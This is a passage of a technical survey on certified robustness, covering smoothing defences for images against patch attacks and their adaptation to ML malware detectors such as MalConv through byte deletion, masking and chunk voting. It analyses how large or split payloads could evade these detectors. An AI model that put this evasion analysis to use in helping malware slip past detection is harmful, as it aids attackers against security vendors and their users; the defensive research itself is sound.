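A rival method by Lee and colleagues replaced the hidden pixels with random values instead of a NULL symbol. Its medians were 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet, where it counted each colour value as a separate pixel. Levine and Feizi attributed the gap to how much information each copy carries about the original image. In an ImageNet-sized example, a copy with NULL symbols carried about 116,000 bits and a copy with random values about 51,000, although both kept roughly a tenth of the values. The copy with random values carries less because the network cannot distinguish them from the genuine ones. The same reasoning applies to bytes, since a random byte looks exactly like a real one.

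### Classifying every strip of an image

Some attackers can change only one area of an image, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign. In these patch attacks, the attacker can change the pixels inside a square by any amount. One such attack, LaVAN, reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0% with a 42 × 42 pixel patch on 299 × 299 pixel images, about 2% of the area.

Random ablation gives weak guarantees against patches, because scattered pixels are likely to include at least one from the patch. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) illustrates this with an 8 × 8 image and a 3 × 3 patch. If the base classifier sees four scattered pixels, the chance that at least one lies in the patch is 46%, compared with 25% if it sees a 2 × 2 block. The base classifier is also more accurate on blocks, because neighbouring pixels show more of an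 object than isolated ones.

Their method shows the base classifier one square block or one full-height band of columns at a time, covers every possible position, and counts the votes. This is feasible because there are few positions. An image 32 pixels wide has 32 bands (those at the edge wrap around), whereas there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels out of 784. The method is called "(de)randomized" because it counts every vote instead of sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty rather than with 99.9% confidence.

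A patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 of the bands of width s. Each touched band can take one vote from the leading class and give one to a rival, so the verdict is safe if

votes for the leader > votes for any rival + 2(m + s − 1)

On CIFAR-10, a patch 5 pixels wide touches 8 of the 32 bands when each band is 4 pixels wide, so the leading class must be ahead by more than 16 votes to be sure of winning under attack. If it has 25 votes and its only rival has 7, the worst possible attack changes the count to 17 against 15, and the leading class still wins.

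Bands did better than blocks. Against 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, they reached 57.6% certified accuracy and 83.8% clean accuracy, compared with 30.3% and 47.8% for the previous certified defence, by Chiang and colleagues. Counting every band instead of sampling them accounted for about 7 percentage points of the certified accuracy. On ImageNet, with 42 × 42 patches, certified accuracy was only 13.9% and clean accuracy 44.6%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because Xiang and colleagues soon found a tighter certificate, and *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that using vision transformers as base classifiers improved both certified accuracy and speed.

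The certificate covers a patch of a stated size in one place. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) objects that real image defects may be irregular or occur in several places at once, and that the method reduces accuracy and adds computing time. Levine and Feizi tested their own classifier against an attack that changed every pixel slightly and so reached every band. Under that attack, it was somewhat less accurate than an undefended classifier. For files, the comparable threat is an attacker who rewrites instructions throughout the code.

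### What changes when the input is a file

Gaussian noise suits data in which a small change in a number is a small change in meaning. Machine code is different. On ordinary PCs, the byte 0x74 (116 in decimal) starts an instruction that jumps to another place in the program if two values are equal, and 0x75 starts one that jumps if they are not equal, according to *Jcc*, the entry on conditional jumps in Intel's instruction reference. Changing the byte by 1, the smallest possible numerical change, therefore reverses the condition for the jump.

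Noise also produces values that no file can contain. Adding 0.3 to byte 116 gives 116.3, which is not a byte. Huang and colleagues call this a type mismatch. Rounding to the nearest whole number would give a valid byte, but which byte it gave would still depend on a numerical order that has no meaning in the program.

File length causes a separate problem, because L2 distance compares two lists position by position and so needs them to be the same length. Padding all files to a fixed length would not solve this, since an injection would still shift the bytes after it. Huang and colleagues note that a guarantee of this kind excludes sequences that are even slightly misaligned. Pixel ablation has the same weakness, because it also counts differing positions. Suppose a short injection makes 300,000 positions differ in a file of a million bytes. Each copy could then keep only one byte, because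 with two, the chance that at least one had changed would be 1 − 0.7², or 51%, and no certificate would be possible.

Patch smoothing suits payloads that come in one piece better, but it also assumes a fixed-size input, and an insertion would change the later strips just as it changes MalConv's later windows. The number of strips is another problem. An image 32 pixels wide needs 32 votes, while a file of two million bytes would need two million if the base classifier had to examine a chunk at every position.

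Attacks on malware detectors can also be too large for smoothing to certify against. The L2 radius measures how faint a change is, but malware authors don't need to keep their changes faint. Even if byte values were meaningful numbers scaled from 0 to 1, replacing the 58 bytes of the DOS header that Demetrio and colleagues changed could move the file by up to √58, or about 7.6. A payload of 1,024 bytes could move it by up to 32. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the largest radius that smoothing can certify is about 1.9.

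In another respect, image certificates guarantee more than a malware detector needs. They cover every change within the radius, including the many that would stop a program from working. An attacker has no use for those changes, but the detector still needs a large enough majority to withstand them.

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, conclude that random noise may be a poor defence for files because attackers put their payloads in specific places. The size of the payloads is a stronger objection than their location. A guarantee requires the original file and the attacked file to produce similar collections of noisy copies, and the payloads that Gibert and colleagues have in mind usually run to thousands of bytes, which makes the collections very different. Location is not in itself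 a reason to reject random noise because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the noise need not resemble the attack. Their own method proves protection against insertions by deleting bytes.

### Gaussian noise on byte embeddings

A defender can still use Gaussian noise with MalConv by adding it to the output of the embedding layer, which is real-valued. *Adversarial EXEmples* says this layer is meant to place bytes with similar behaviour close together, so distances between embedded vectors might reflect similarity in behaviour, which distances between byte values do not.

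In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) tried this with σ = 0.3. They trained one MalConv model normally and another with noise on the embedded bytes, then corrupted the test files' bytes at levels from 10% to 40%. Recall in the table is the share of malicious files that the detector caught.

| Corruption | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, smoothed | Recall, base | Recall, smoothed |
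|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.70% | 98.33% | 99.26% | 97.11% |
| 10% | 97.18% | 98.56% | 99.66% | 97.83% |
| 20% | 91.93% | 98.59% | 99.83% | 98.61% |
| 30% | 80.64% | 98.06% | 99.96% | 99.20% |
| 40% | 65.54% | 94.76% | 100.00% | 99.56% |

At the 40% level, the smoothed model was more accurate, at 94.76% against 65.54%. The corruption is best understood as random damage. Giri and colleagues call it an attack, but they label its levels as noise and describe no gradient, search or other method for choosing bytes that would mislead the network. Corruption on that scale would also break almost any program, so the damaged files are not adversarial malware examples.

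The errors also differed from those that evasion causes. Successful evasion lowers recall, but the base model's recall rose with the corruption until it caught every malicious file. Its accuracy fell because it labelled more and more damaged benign files as malware, and at 40% corruption only 59% of its alarms were correct. Smoothing prevented most of these false alarms, but the smoothed model missed more malicious files than the base model at every corruption level, including on undamaged files.

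The same paper did test edits meant to keep programs working, but on a different detector, a decision-tree model that uses the 2,381 EMBER features. After a tool called PyMetaEngine rewrote the code of malicious files, the unsmoothed model still caught 99.80% of them. Its recall fell to 84.14% only when the researchers also added noise to the features at the 40% level. That noise changes the feature values directly, and there is no evidence that any working program has the altered values.

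Giri and colleagues report certified radii for this feature-based model, using the formula R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) and 50 votes per file. The formula requires Gaussian noise on every feature, but their method sets a fifth of the feature groups to zero and adds noise to only a tenth of the remaining features. Any given feature is therefore unchanged in about 72% of the copies. If a decision tree has a threshold very close to that feature's value, a tiny change to the feature could alter the verdict on all of those copies at once. The proof by Cohen and colleagues rules this out only when every feature receives noise, so the reported radii are not proven guarantees.

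Adding noise to every embedded number in MalConv would satisfy the formula, but Giri and colleagues report no radii for it. With 50 votes, σ = 0.3 and their method of bounding p, R could not exceed about 0.3 even if the vote were unanimous. R would also be a distance between embedded vectors, so a defender would have to convert it into a number of bytes. If an attacker replaces n bytes and each replacement moves its vector by a distance t, the total distance is t√n. Replacing 58 bytes would stay within a radius of 0.3 only if t were below about 0.04, which is much less than the noise.

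Training determines the embedding table, so nothing keeps the vectors that close together. If every vector became ten times longer and the weights of the next layer ten times smaller, the network would give the same results on clean files. The noise would be only a tenth as large relative to the vectors, so noisy copies would be easier to classify, but the same radius would cover far fewer byte changes. Training with noise may even spread the vectors apart, since doing so can reduce the network's errors. An insertion would also change most of the vectors after it. The 2026 results therefore give no guarantee about how many bytes of a real file an attacker can change.

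## Random ablation and deletion of single bytes

Unlike adding noise to bytes, hiding them from the base classifier does not depend on their numerical values. Researchers have tried two ways of hiding random bytes in program files. Masking replaces a byte with a blank symbol and leaves the others in place. Deletion removes the byte and closes the gap, which allows a proof of robustness to cover insertions.

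### Masking bytes

*Towards a Practical Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors* (Gibert, Zizzo and Le, 2023) adapts Levine and Feizi's pixel ablation to MalConv. The detector makes each copy of a file by replacing every byte, independently with probability p, with the padding symbol normally used to fill the space after short files. At p = 0.2, each copy of a million-byte file hides about 200,000 bytes. The padding symbol's embedding is all zeros, so a hidden byte adds nothing to a filter's response. The base classifier trains on such copies and votes on 100 of them at test time.

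Levine and Feizi kept a fixed number of pixels, which works when all images have the same size. Program files range from 97 bytes, the minimum for a PE file, to many megabytes. Hiding a fixed number of bytes would blank out the smallest files and leave the largest almost unchanged, so Gibert and colleagues hide a fixed proportion instead. They also group files of similar size during training to limit padding.

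They tested values of p from 0.1 to 0.5 on BODMAS, which has 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign files from 2019 and 2020. They trained on the oldest files and tested on the newest. They kept only files of up to 1 MB, about 77,000, to save computing time and leave room for attacks that add bytes.

These rates are too low to guarantee that a verdict withstands altered bytes. Levine and Feizi's argument for pixels, applied to bytes, guarantees a verdict only if the altered bytes are hidden in more than half of the copies. At p = 0.2, a single altered byte is visible in 80% of them. At p = 0.5, certifying one byte would require a unanimous vote over all possible copies, which no sample can establish. Gibert and colleagues present the method as a practical defence and evaluate it by its performance under attack.

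Light masking may still disrupt a payload that depends on exact byte patterns. At p = 0.2, a run of ten bytes survives intact in only about 11% of copies. But the masking damages the malware's own patterns at the same rate and leaves 80% of a long benign payload visible. In a later summary of the work, Gibert and colleagues describe the gain in robustness as slight and say attacks with huge payloads bypass the defence.

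### Deleting bytes

Injecting bytes into a file shifts the bytes after them, so masked copies of the modified file no longer match masked copies of the original. RS-Del, the method of Huang and colleagues, avoids this by deleting each byte independently with probability d and joining the rest.

Suppose a file contains the bytes 10 20 30 40 and an attacker inserts 99 after the first, giving 10 99 20 30 40. When random deletion removes the 99, it also undoes the shift in the later bytes, so the result is a copy that random deletion could have produced from the original file. If the deletion probability d is high, this happens in most copies, and the two files receive nearly the same votes.

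Deletion also shortens the copies, which makes training faster. At a rate of 99%, one pass over the training data took Huang and colleagues 329 seconds with deletion and 1,788 seconds with masking, which leaves every copy at full length.

### The edit-distance certificate

Let μ be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a random copy of the original file. Huang and colleagues prove that after any combination of r insertions, deletions and substitutions, this probability is still at least

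μ − 1 + dʳ

With two classes and an ordinary majority vote, the verdict cannot change while this number is at least one half. Solving for r gives the certified radius in bytes, rounded down to a whole number:

R = ⌊ log(3/2 − μ) / log d ⌋

At d = 0.995, a winning share of 90% gives a radius of 101 bytes, and a share of 75% gives 57.

For substitutions, the bound comes from the same argument as Levine and Feizi's certificate for pixels. If an attacker overwrites r bytes and each byte is deleted independently with probability d, all r are deleted with probability dʳ, so the winning label can lose at most 1 − dʳ of the vote.

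For r inserted bytes, the bound improves to μdʳ, because with probability dʳ all the inserted bytes are deleted, leaving a random copy of the original, which gets the winning label with probability μ. For r bytes that the attacker deletes, the bound is 1 − (1 − μ)/dʳ. When nearly all copies get the same label, this deletion bound allows far more edits than the general formula, over a thousand bytes at d = 0.995. Substitution is the attacker's most effective edit because it removes an original byte and adds a new one but counts only once towards the edit distance.

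An attacker can also mix the three kinds of edit. The proof handles this with the longest common subsequence, the longest series of bytes that appears in the same order in both files. For example, the original file 10 20 30 40 and the attacked file 10 99 20 31 40 differ by one insertion and one substitution, and their longest common subsequence is 10 20 40. If random deletion removes the 30 from the original, all the remaining bytes belong to this subsequence. Deleting the 99 and the 31 from the attacked file, along with any other bytes deleted from the original, leaves the same result.

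The proof pairs up all such deletions. Both deletions in a pair leave the same bytes, so the base classifier must give both results the same label. The probabilities of the two deletions differ only by a factor of d for each extra byte in the attacked file, because that byte must also be deleted. For copies without a partner, the proof assumes the worst case, in which the base classifier assigns the winning label to all those made from the original file and to none of those made from the attacked file.

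This assumption is pessimistic. Cohen and colleagues identified the exact worst case for Gaussian noise, but Huang and colleagues found that approach intractable for edit distance. The true radius may therefore be larger than the certified one, though Huang and colleagues have some evidence that the gap is small for attacks that only substitute bytes. Nobody can improve the masking certificate for such attacks without more information about the base classifier, and the deletion certificate is at least as strong when the rates and vote shares are equal.

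The two formulas differ by only about 0.002 percentage points of the vote for 128 edits to a million-byte file at a rate of 99.5%. In experiments, though, RS-Del had clearly higher certified accuracy than masking at every radius, so the base classifier must account for most of the advantage. Training on masked copies converged more slowly and ended with a higher error because nearly all of the input was the blank symbol.

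### Sampling error

Nobody can compute μ exactly, because a file of n bytes has 2ⁿ possible sets of bytes to delete. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 copies with random deletions to choose the verdict and another 4,000 to find a lower bound on μ with 95% confidence. If the bound is below one half, the detector abstains.

Sampling reduces the radius very little when the vote is clear. If all 4,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.9993, which reduces the largest radius at d = 0.995 from 138 bytes to 137. The confidence level applies to each file separately, so the procedure has up to a 5% chance of certifying too large a radius for any given file. Cohen and colleagues allowed only 0.1% for images. At their level, a file with a unanimous vote would still have a radius of 137 bytes, so the looser level does not explain the headline result.

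Running time is a larger drawback. For a 1 MB file and a deletion rate of 99%, making 1,000 copies took 8.8 seconds and classifying them took 0.04 seconds. The code made the copies in a single process on a CPU, so a better implementation could be much faster.

### Deletion rate, radius and accuracy

Even a perfect base classifier, with μ = 1, cannot give a radius above

log(1/2) / log d

The deletion rate therefore limits how many byte edits a detector can certify, however good its network is. A rate of 3% gives a limit of 0.2 edits, which rounds down to zero, while a rate of 97% allows up to 22. These two rates are easy to confuse because a detector that deletes 3% of bytes keeps 97%. Certifying a single edit takes a deletion rate of at least 50%, and certifying 128 edits takes at least 99.46%.

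Huang and colleagues' main result is a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes, with a deletion rate of 99.5%. At that rate, a file can be certified at this radius only if the lower bound on its winning share is above about 97.4%. The table gives their results at other rates, with MalConv as the base classifier. In every row, the largest possible radius they report matches the formula.

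| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius (bytes) | Median radius on Sleipnir2 (bytes) | Clean accuracy, Sleipnir2 | Clean accuracy, VTFeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no smoothing | – | – | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% | – |
| 95% | 13 | 13 | 97.8% | – |
| 97% | 22 | 22 | 97.4% | 92.1% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% | 86.9% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% | – |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% | – |

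On Sleipnir2, accuracy hardly changes with the deletion rate up to 99.5%, then drops by almost 13 points at 99.9%. But the network misses more malware at 99.5% deletion, even though its overall accuracy is nearly the same. With false alarms held at 0.5% of benign files, it missed 6.8% of malicious files, compared with 1.8% for the unsmoothed network. The researchers set the false-alarm rate on the test files themselves, which a vendor cannot do with files that have not yet arrived.

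The 91% comes from Sleipnir2, which appears to be the easier dataset. It combines malware from a public archive with benign files from a single Windows 7 installation, and has about 42,000 training files. VTFeed has about 223,000, drawn from two weeks of submissions to VirusTotal, a service that runs dozens of anti-virus products on each file. On VTFeed, a deletion rate of 99% reduced accuracy by 12 points. The paper's stated maximum loss of 7% on VTFeed is correct only for the 97% deletion rate. VTFeed's terms of use prevented the researchers from using it on their computing cluster, and they report no result for it at 99.5% deletion.

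Surprisingly, a network can classify programs from very few bytes. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a million-byte file shrinks to about 5,000 bytes, which fill only ten of MalConv's windows. Each neighbour of a surviving byte has only a 1 in 200 chance of surviving too, so almost no instruction or text string is left whole.

Huang and colleagues suggest two explanations. The one that fits better is that some signals survive deletion, such as the size of the file and how often each byte value occurs. The other, that 1,000 copies together include most of the file, cannot explain the large radii, because a median radius of 137 bytes means that almost every copy of a typical file gets the winning label on its own. If the network relies on byte frequencies, an attacker can presumably mislead it by adding enough benign content to change them.

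### Larger radii for malware

Since attackers have little reason to cause false alarms, RS-Del can label a file as malware when far fewer than half of its copies look malicious. With a threshold of 5%, an attacker has to make more than 95% of the copies look benign to evade detection, and the largest possible radius for malware rises to log(0.05)/log(0.995), or 597 bytes.

At this threshold, the median radius for malicious files rose from 137 to 578 bytes, while the median for benign files fell from 137 to 10. The share of missed malware stayed at about 7% and the false alarm rate at 0.5%, because Huang and colleagues made the base classifier less likely to label a copy malicious. This adjustment limits the gain from lowering the threshold further. At 1%, the median for malware rose only to 582 bytes, and at 0.5% it fell to 506, although the theoretical maximum had risen to 1,057.

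RS-Del can also delete whole instructions, which it identifies with a disassembler (a program that translates machine code into readable instructions). Each byte outside the code is still treated as its own unit. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, accuracy was 96.8% and the median certified radius was 137 units. Since one unit may be an instruction several bytes long, the certificate can cover more bytes of altered code. Deleting whole instructions is therefore better suited to defending against an attacker who rewrites instructions, but it makes no difference against one who appends data.

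### 128 bytes compared with real payloads

According to Huang and colleagues, a radius of 128 bytes covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ files around a 10 KB original. Most of those files would not run, so the count is a poor measure of security. The researchers also checked a sample of files against a public set of signatures called YARA rules and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker could probably break most of those matches within the certified distance. Small edits are therefore a real concern for signature tools, but attackers may not limit themselves to small edits against a neural network.

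The table applies the formula to payloads of several sizes. All the sizes except 128 and 1,024 bytes are median edit distances that Huang and colleagues measured for published attacks. The deletion rates assume a unanimous vote and a threshold of one half.

| Edit | Size (bytes) | Lowest deletion rate that could certify it | Bytes left of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the DOS header | 58 | 98.8% | about 11,900 |
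| Headline radius | 128 | 99.46% | about 5,400 |
| Payload between headers and sections | 1,024 | 99.93% | about 680 |
| Moving code to a new section | 17,200 | 99.996% | about 40 |
| Filling slack and overlay | 34,700 | 99.998% | about 20 |
| Adding benign sections (GAMMA) | 2,100,000 | 99.99997% | fewer than 1 |

The certificate is useful against edits to the DOS header, which are well within 128 bytes. It fails for a payload of 1,024 bytes, because the required rate exceeds 99.9%. Accuracy on Sleipnir2 had already fallen to 83.7% at 99.9%. For the larger attacks, each copy would contain too few bytes to fill one of MalConv's windows. In their 2024 work on chunk voting, Gibert and colleagues object that 128 bytes is too few because current attacks usually change thousands.

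Their objection is right about the guarantee, and Huang and colleagues themselves describe certification against thousands or millions of changed bytes as an open problem. A detector may still withstand an attack that its certificate does not cover, because the proof must hold even for the worst possible base classifier and for edits that would break the program. Only tests with actual attacks can show whether a particular detector does.

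### Deletion rates that depend on length

A fixed deletion rate leaves far fewer bytes in a short file than in a long one. At 99.5%, a file of 10,000 bytes shrinks to about 50, while a file of two million keeps about 10,000. The long file could probably lose a larger share of its bytes without becoming hard to classify, and a higher rate would raise its maximum radius.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) increases the deletion rate with the input length n. In the experiments, this rate is the larger of a fixed minimum and 1 − k/n, so inputs of above-average length keep about k elements. For example, if the minimum rate is 90%, the average text has 200 words and k is 20, a text of 1,000 words loses 98% of its words and a text of 50 words loses 90%. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups inputs by length and uses training data to find the best number of elements to keep for each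 group.

The original proof no longer works, because an attacker who adds or removes elements also changes the deletion rate. Two matching copies then differ in probability by a factor that depends on how many elements remain. The new proof assumes that the base classifier's votes for the winning label fall on the copies whose probability shrinks most under the attack. It checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions at increasing distances until some combination could change the verdict.

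Huang and colleagues tested AdaptDel on Yelp reviews, film reviews, spam emails and unreliable news, but not on malware. Compared with earlier methods, including CERT-ED, a fixed-rate deletion method for text, it increased the average certified radius by more than 50%, with a loss in clean accuracy of at most 2%. The paper also reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each further edit allowed multiplies that number by at least the size of the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, so the increase may amount to only a few edits.

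The gains were largest for long inputs, which makes the idea attractive for programs, but the certificate would probably still not cover payloads of thousands of bytes. If a detector kept 5,000 bytes of a two-million-byte file, the deletion rate would be 99.75% and the largest certified radius roughly 280 bytes. A length-dependent rate might also help an attacker who exceeds the certified distance. Adding two million benign bytes to a million-byte program would leave only about 1,700 of the program's own bytes in each copy, whereas a fixed rate of 99.5% would still leave 5,000.

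## Majority voting over chunks of a file

Masking and deletion select bytes one at a time, so unless the rate is very high, part of a long payload survives in nearly every copy. In chunk voting, the base classifier labels each contiguous chunk of bytes without access to the rest of the file. A payload written in one place falls inside only a few chunks, so the remaining votes come from chunks that contain none of the attacker's bytes.

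The method is based on the bands that Levine and Feizi used on images, and two groups adapted it to program files in 2023. Gibert, Zizzo and Le, in *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors*, cut each file into chunks of a fixed size. Saha and colleagues cut each file into a fixed number of equal windows and called their detector DRSM (De-Randomized Smoothed MalConv).

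### Training and voting

The base classifier is an ordinary network, usually MalConv. In each pass over the training data, Gibert and colleagues cut one chunk from a random position in each file and train the network to predict the whole file's label from it. A chunk that holds only an icon is therefore labelled malicious if it comes from a malicious program, and such labels cause some of the failures of chunk voting.

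These defences remove everything outside the chunk, whereas Levine and Feizi replaced the hidden part of an image with a NULL symbol. Removal shrinks the input from up to a million bytes to as few as 512, so training takes much less compute. It also discards the chunk's position in the file, whereas masking an image preserves the position of the visible part.

Because the network receives only one chunk of a file per pass, it takes many passes to cover most of the file. For chunks of 1 to 5% of the file, Gibert and colleagues allowed up to 50 passes and stopped early if performance on the validation files declined. Fifty passes cover about 93% of the bytes in the middle of a large file with 5% chunks, but only about 40% with 1% chunks.

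To classify a new file x, the detector classifies many of its chunks separately and counts the votes. If n_m(x) chunks look malicious and n_b(x) look benign, the verdict is

malware if n_m(x) ≥ n_b(x), otherwise benign

Like this rule, DRSM and the detectors with fixed-size chunks label a file as malware when the vote is tied. Each chunk counts as one vote whether the network scores it 0.51 or 0.99, so an attacker gains a vote only by pushing a chunk's score across the threshold.

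Gibert and colleagues found that classifying a file from a single chunk was clearly less accurate than taking a majority vote over its chunks. If each of 21 chunks were classified correctly 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. But chunks of the same program share a compiler, libraries and often a packer, so their errors are not independent and voting improves accuracy by less than this.

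### Where the chunks go

Gibert and colleagues proposed two ways of placing chunks whose size is a percentage of the file. Randomized chunk-based ablation (RCA) draws the starting positions at random. Structural chunk-based ablation (SCA) takes chunks in order from the start of the file to the end. Both use the same trained network and differ only in which chunks it classifies.

| Scheme | Chunk size | Positions | Part of the file covered |
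|---|---|---|---|
| RCA | 1, 2 or 5% of the file | random | depends on the draw |
| SCA | 1, 2 or 5% of the file | in order, sometimes overlapping | all of it, given enough chunks |
| DRSM | a 2 MB input divided by 4 to 24 | side by side | the first 2 MB |
| Fixed-size chunks | 512 to 4,096 bytes | side by side | all of it |

In SCA, the number of chunks determines how much they overlap. Twenty chunks that each cover 5% of the file fit side by side without overlapping. If the detector takes 100 chunks from a million-byte file, each 50,000-byte chunk starts only about 10,000 bytes after the previous one, so the two share about 80% of their content. Overlap helps because a pattern cut by one chunk's boundary can appear whole in another chunk. With fixed, non-overlapping chunks of 512 bytes, boundaries cut about a fifth of all 100-byte patterns, and no chunk contains those patterns whole.

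The pseudocode published for SCA does not produce this layout. Followed literally on a million-byte file, it would start all 20 chunks at byte 0, and with 100 chunks it would start 74 of them beyond the end of the file. The experiments probably used different code, since the detector was highly accurate, but the prose description is a better basis for reimplementing SCA than the pseudocode.

The word "structural" also overstates how much SCA uses the file's structure. The network does not know where a chunk came from, and the vote ignores order, so shuffling the chunks would leave the verdict unchanged. SCA's advantage over RCA is that it covers the file evenly. Twenty random chunks, each 5% of a large file, miss about a third of the bytes in the middle, though 100 such chunks miss fewer than 1%. RCA can also give different verdicts on the same file when the vote is close.

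Randomly placed chunks cover the two ends of a file less often than the middle, regardless of the number of chunks. In a million-byte file, a 50,000-byte chunk includes part of the first 1,024 bytes, where the headers usually are, only if it starts within those 1,024 bytes. The chance of this is about 0.1%, so even 100 random chunks miss the headers completely about nine times out of ten.

Chunks sized as a percentage of the file work poorly for very small and very large files. A 5% chunk is 250 bytes in a 5,000-byte program, half the width of one MalConv filter, and more than 13 MB in the largest EMBER 2018 file, which is 271 MB. Fixed-size chunks avoid both problems but give small files few votes. Gibert and colleagues note that a 10,000-byte file yields only three chunks of 4,096 bytes. Their fixed-size detector also pads the headers and each section with zeros to a whole number of chunks,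 which matters mainly for the guarantees the method can provide.

### How much of the vote a payload can reach

Take a file of n bytes that contains a payload of m bytes well away from either end, and a random chunk of c bytes. The chunk can start at n − c + 1 positions, and c + m − 1 of them make it overlap the payload. The share of random chunks that touch the payload is therefore

(c + m − 1) / (n − c + 1)

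For a million-byte file, a 4,096-byte payload and 50,000-byte chunks, 54,095 of the 950,001 possible chunks contain payload bytes, so the payload can affect only about 5.7% of the votes.

Masking 20% of bytes individually, by contrast, leaves about 3,277 of the 4,096 payload bytes visible in each copy, and the chance that a copy hides all of them is practically zero. The attacker can therefore influence every vote.

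The payload makes up about 0.4% of the base classifier's input on average under either scheme, but chunk voting concentrates it in a few votes. A chunk that contains the whole payload is about 8% payload, so an attacker can probably flip it more easily than the undivided file. In plain MalConv, global max pooling lets one window with a strong response affect the verdict on the whole file. Chunk voting confines this effect to the chunks that contain the window.

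Whether an attack succeeds depends on the original vote margin as well as on the payload. Suppose all 100 chunks of a malicious file look malicious and the payload flips the six it touches. The vote is still 94 to 6 for malicious. If only 54 chunks had looked malicious, flipping six of them would leave 48 votes against 52, and the file would pass as benign.

Smaller chunks reduce the payload's share of the votes, because each one extends less far beyond the payload. A million-byte file contains 245 fixed chunks of 4,096 bytes, and the payload touches at most two of them, or 0.8%. In DRSM with four windows, by contrast, even a tiny payload can affect one vote in four, or two if it crosses a boundary. Taking more chunks of the same size does not reduce the share. With 20 chunks side by side, the payload touches one or two, and with 100 overlapping chunks it touches five or six.

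The advantage shrinks as the payload grows. The table assumes that an attacker inserts the payload in the middle of a one-million-byte program, so the total length and the size of a 5% chunk grow with the payload.

| Payload (bytes) | 5% chunks that touch it | 5% chunks that contain nothing else | 4,096-byte chunks that touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 5.7% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 50,000 | 10.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
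| 100,000 | 14.8% | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| 500,000 | 40.4% | 29.8% | 33.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 57.9% | 47.4% | 50.2% |
| 2,000,000 | 75.4% | 64.9% | 66.8% |

Chunk size makes a large difference for short payloads but hardly matters for long ones, because most of the chunks a long payload affects lie wholly inside it. With 5% chunks, a payload of about 740,000 bytes overlaps half the chunks, and with a payload of two million bytes, most chunks consist entirely of payload. The attacker then no longer needs carefully optimised bytes, since ordinary benign content should produce benign votes.

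The calculation also assumes that the payload is in one piece. If the attacker splits the 4,096 bytes into ten pieces and spreads them evenly through the file, each piece touches about 5% of the 50,000-byte chunks, and together they touch about 53%. The same ten pieces touch only about 11 of the 245 fixed chunks, or 4.5%. Each piece would be only about 410 bytes, less than one MalConv window, so it might not flip every chunk it touches. Even so, small chunks are much safer against an attacker who writes in the slack between sections.

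RCA is a special case because its random chunks rarely include either end of a file, which gives it some protection against appended payloads and the Shift attack. In the million-byte file, only about 0.4% of random 5% chunks overlap a 4,096-byte payload at the very end, and about 0.5% overlap one just behind the headers.

### Accuracy on unattacked files

The table lists each detector's chunk sizes from smallest to largest, with accuracy in the same order. The figures for RCA and SCA come from validation files and the rest from test files.

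| Detector | Chunk sizes | Accuracy (%) | Same network without smoothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA | 1, 2, 5% of the file | 86.99, 93.44, 95.66 | 98.03 (test files) |
| SCA | 1, 2, 5% of the file | 87.10, 93.67, 95.90 | 98.03 (test files) |
| DRSM | 24, 20, 16, 12, 8, 4 windows | 90.24, 91.15, 93.30, 95.88, 97.79, 98.18 | 98.61 |
| Fixed chunks, MalConv | 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 bytes | 96.06, 92.90, 95.64, 96.23 | 96.96 |
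| Fixed chunks, MalConvGCT | 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 bytes | 95.75, 96.46, 96.29, 93.26 | 96.71 |
| Fixed chunks, AvastConv | 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 bytes | 96.24, 96.05, 95.85, 95.10 | 98.69 |

On test files, RCA with 5% chunks scored 97.34% and SCA 97.63%, so chunk voting lowers the score by well under one percentage point at that size. Chunk placement makes almost no difference.

Saha and colleagues attribute DRSM's loss of accuracy to smaller windows, which are less likely to contain enough malicious features for a stable prediction. The first two rows of the table seem to support this, but the results for the fixed-size detectors don't. Those detectors reached about 96% accuracy with 512-byte chunks, while DRSM reached 90% with its smallest windows, which are about 85 KB. The two groups used different files, but if window size were the main cause, chunks less than a hundredth of the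 size should have done worse.

Padding may also explain DRSM's loss of accuracy. DRSM fills short files with zeros up to 2 MB before cutting them into windows. With 24 windows, a 500 KB program occupies about six, and the other 18 contain only zeros. The network gives identical windows the same vote, so if DRSM counts the votes from all-zero windows, they are the same for every short file, benign or malicious. The fixed-size detectors divide only the file's real length and add little or no padding. Memorisation cannot explain the loss, because DRSM with 24 windows was no more accurate on its training files (90.22%) than on new ones.

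For RCA and SCA, part of the drop at 1% may come from small files. One per cent of a 30,000-byte program is 300 bytes, which does not fill a MalConv window. The limit of 50 training passes may also contribute, since the network trains on less than half of a large file in those passes.

Small differences in these results mean little. MalConv did worse with 1,024-byte chunks than with 512-byte or 2,048-byte chunks, which no theory of chunk size predicts. AvastConv with fixed chunks reached only about 87% on validation files but 95 to 96% on newer test files. Undefended MalConv scored 98.03% in one of Gibert's studies and 96.96% in the other, on nearly the same files.

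Overall accuracy also does not show that voting over chunks changes the kind of errors a detector makes. On a sample of 500 malicious files, MalConv with 512-byte chunks detected 96.8%, compared with 94.2% for the undefended network, although its overall accuracy was lower. Unless the sample was unusual, the chunk detector must have raised more false alarms on benign programs. RCA and SCA show the same pattern. This would matter to a vendor because false alarms block software that customers need.

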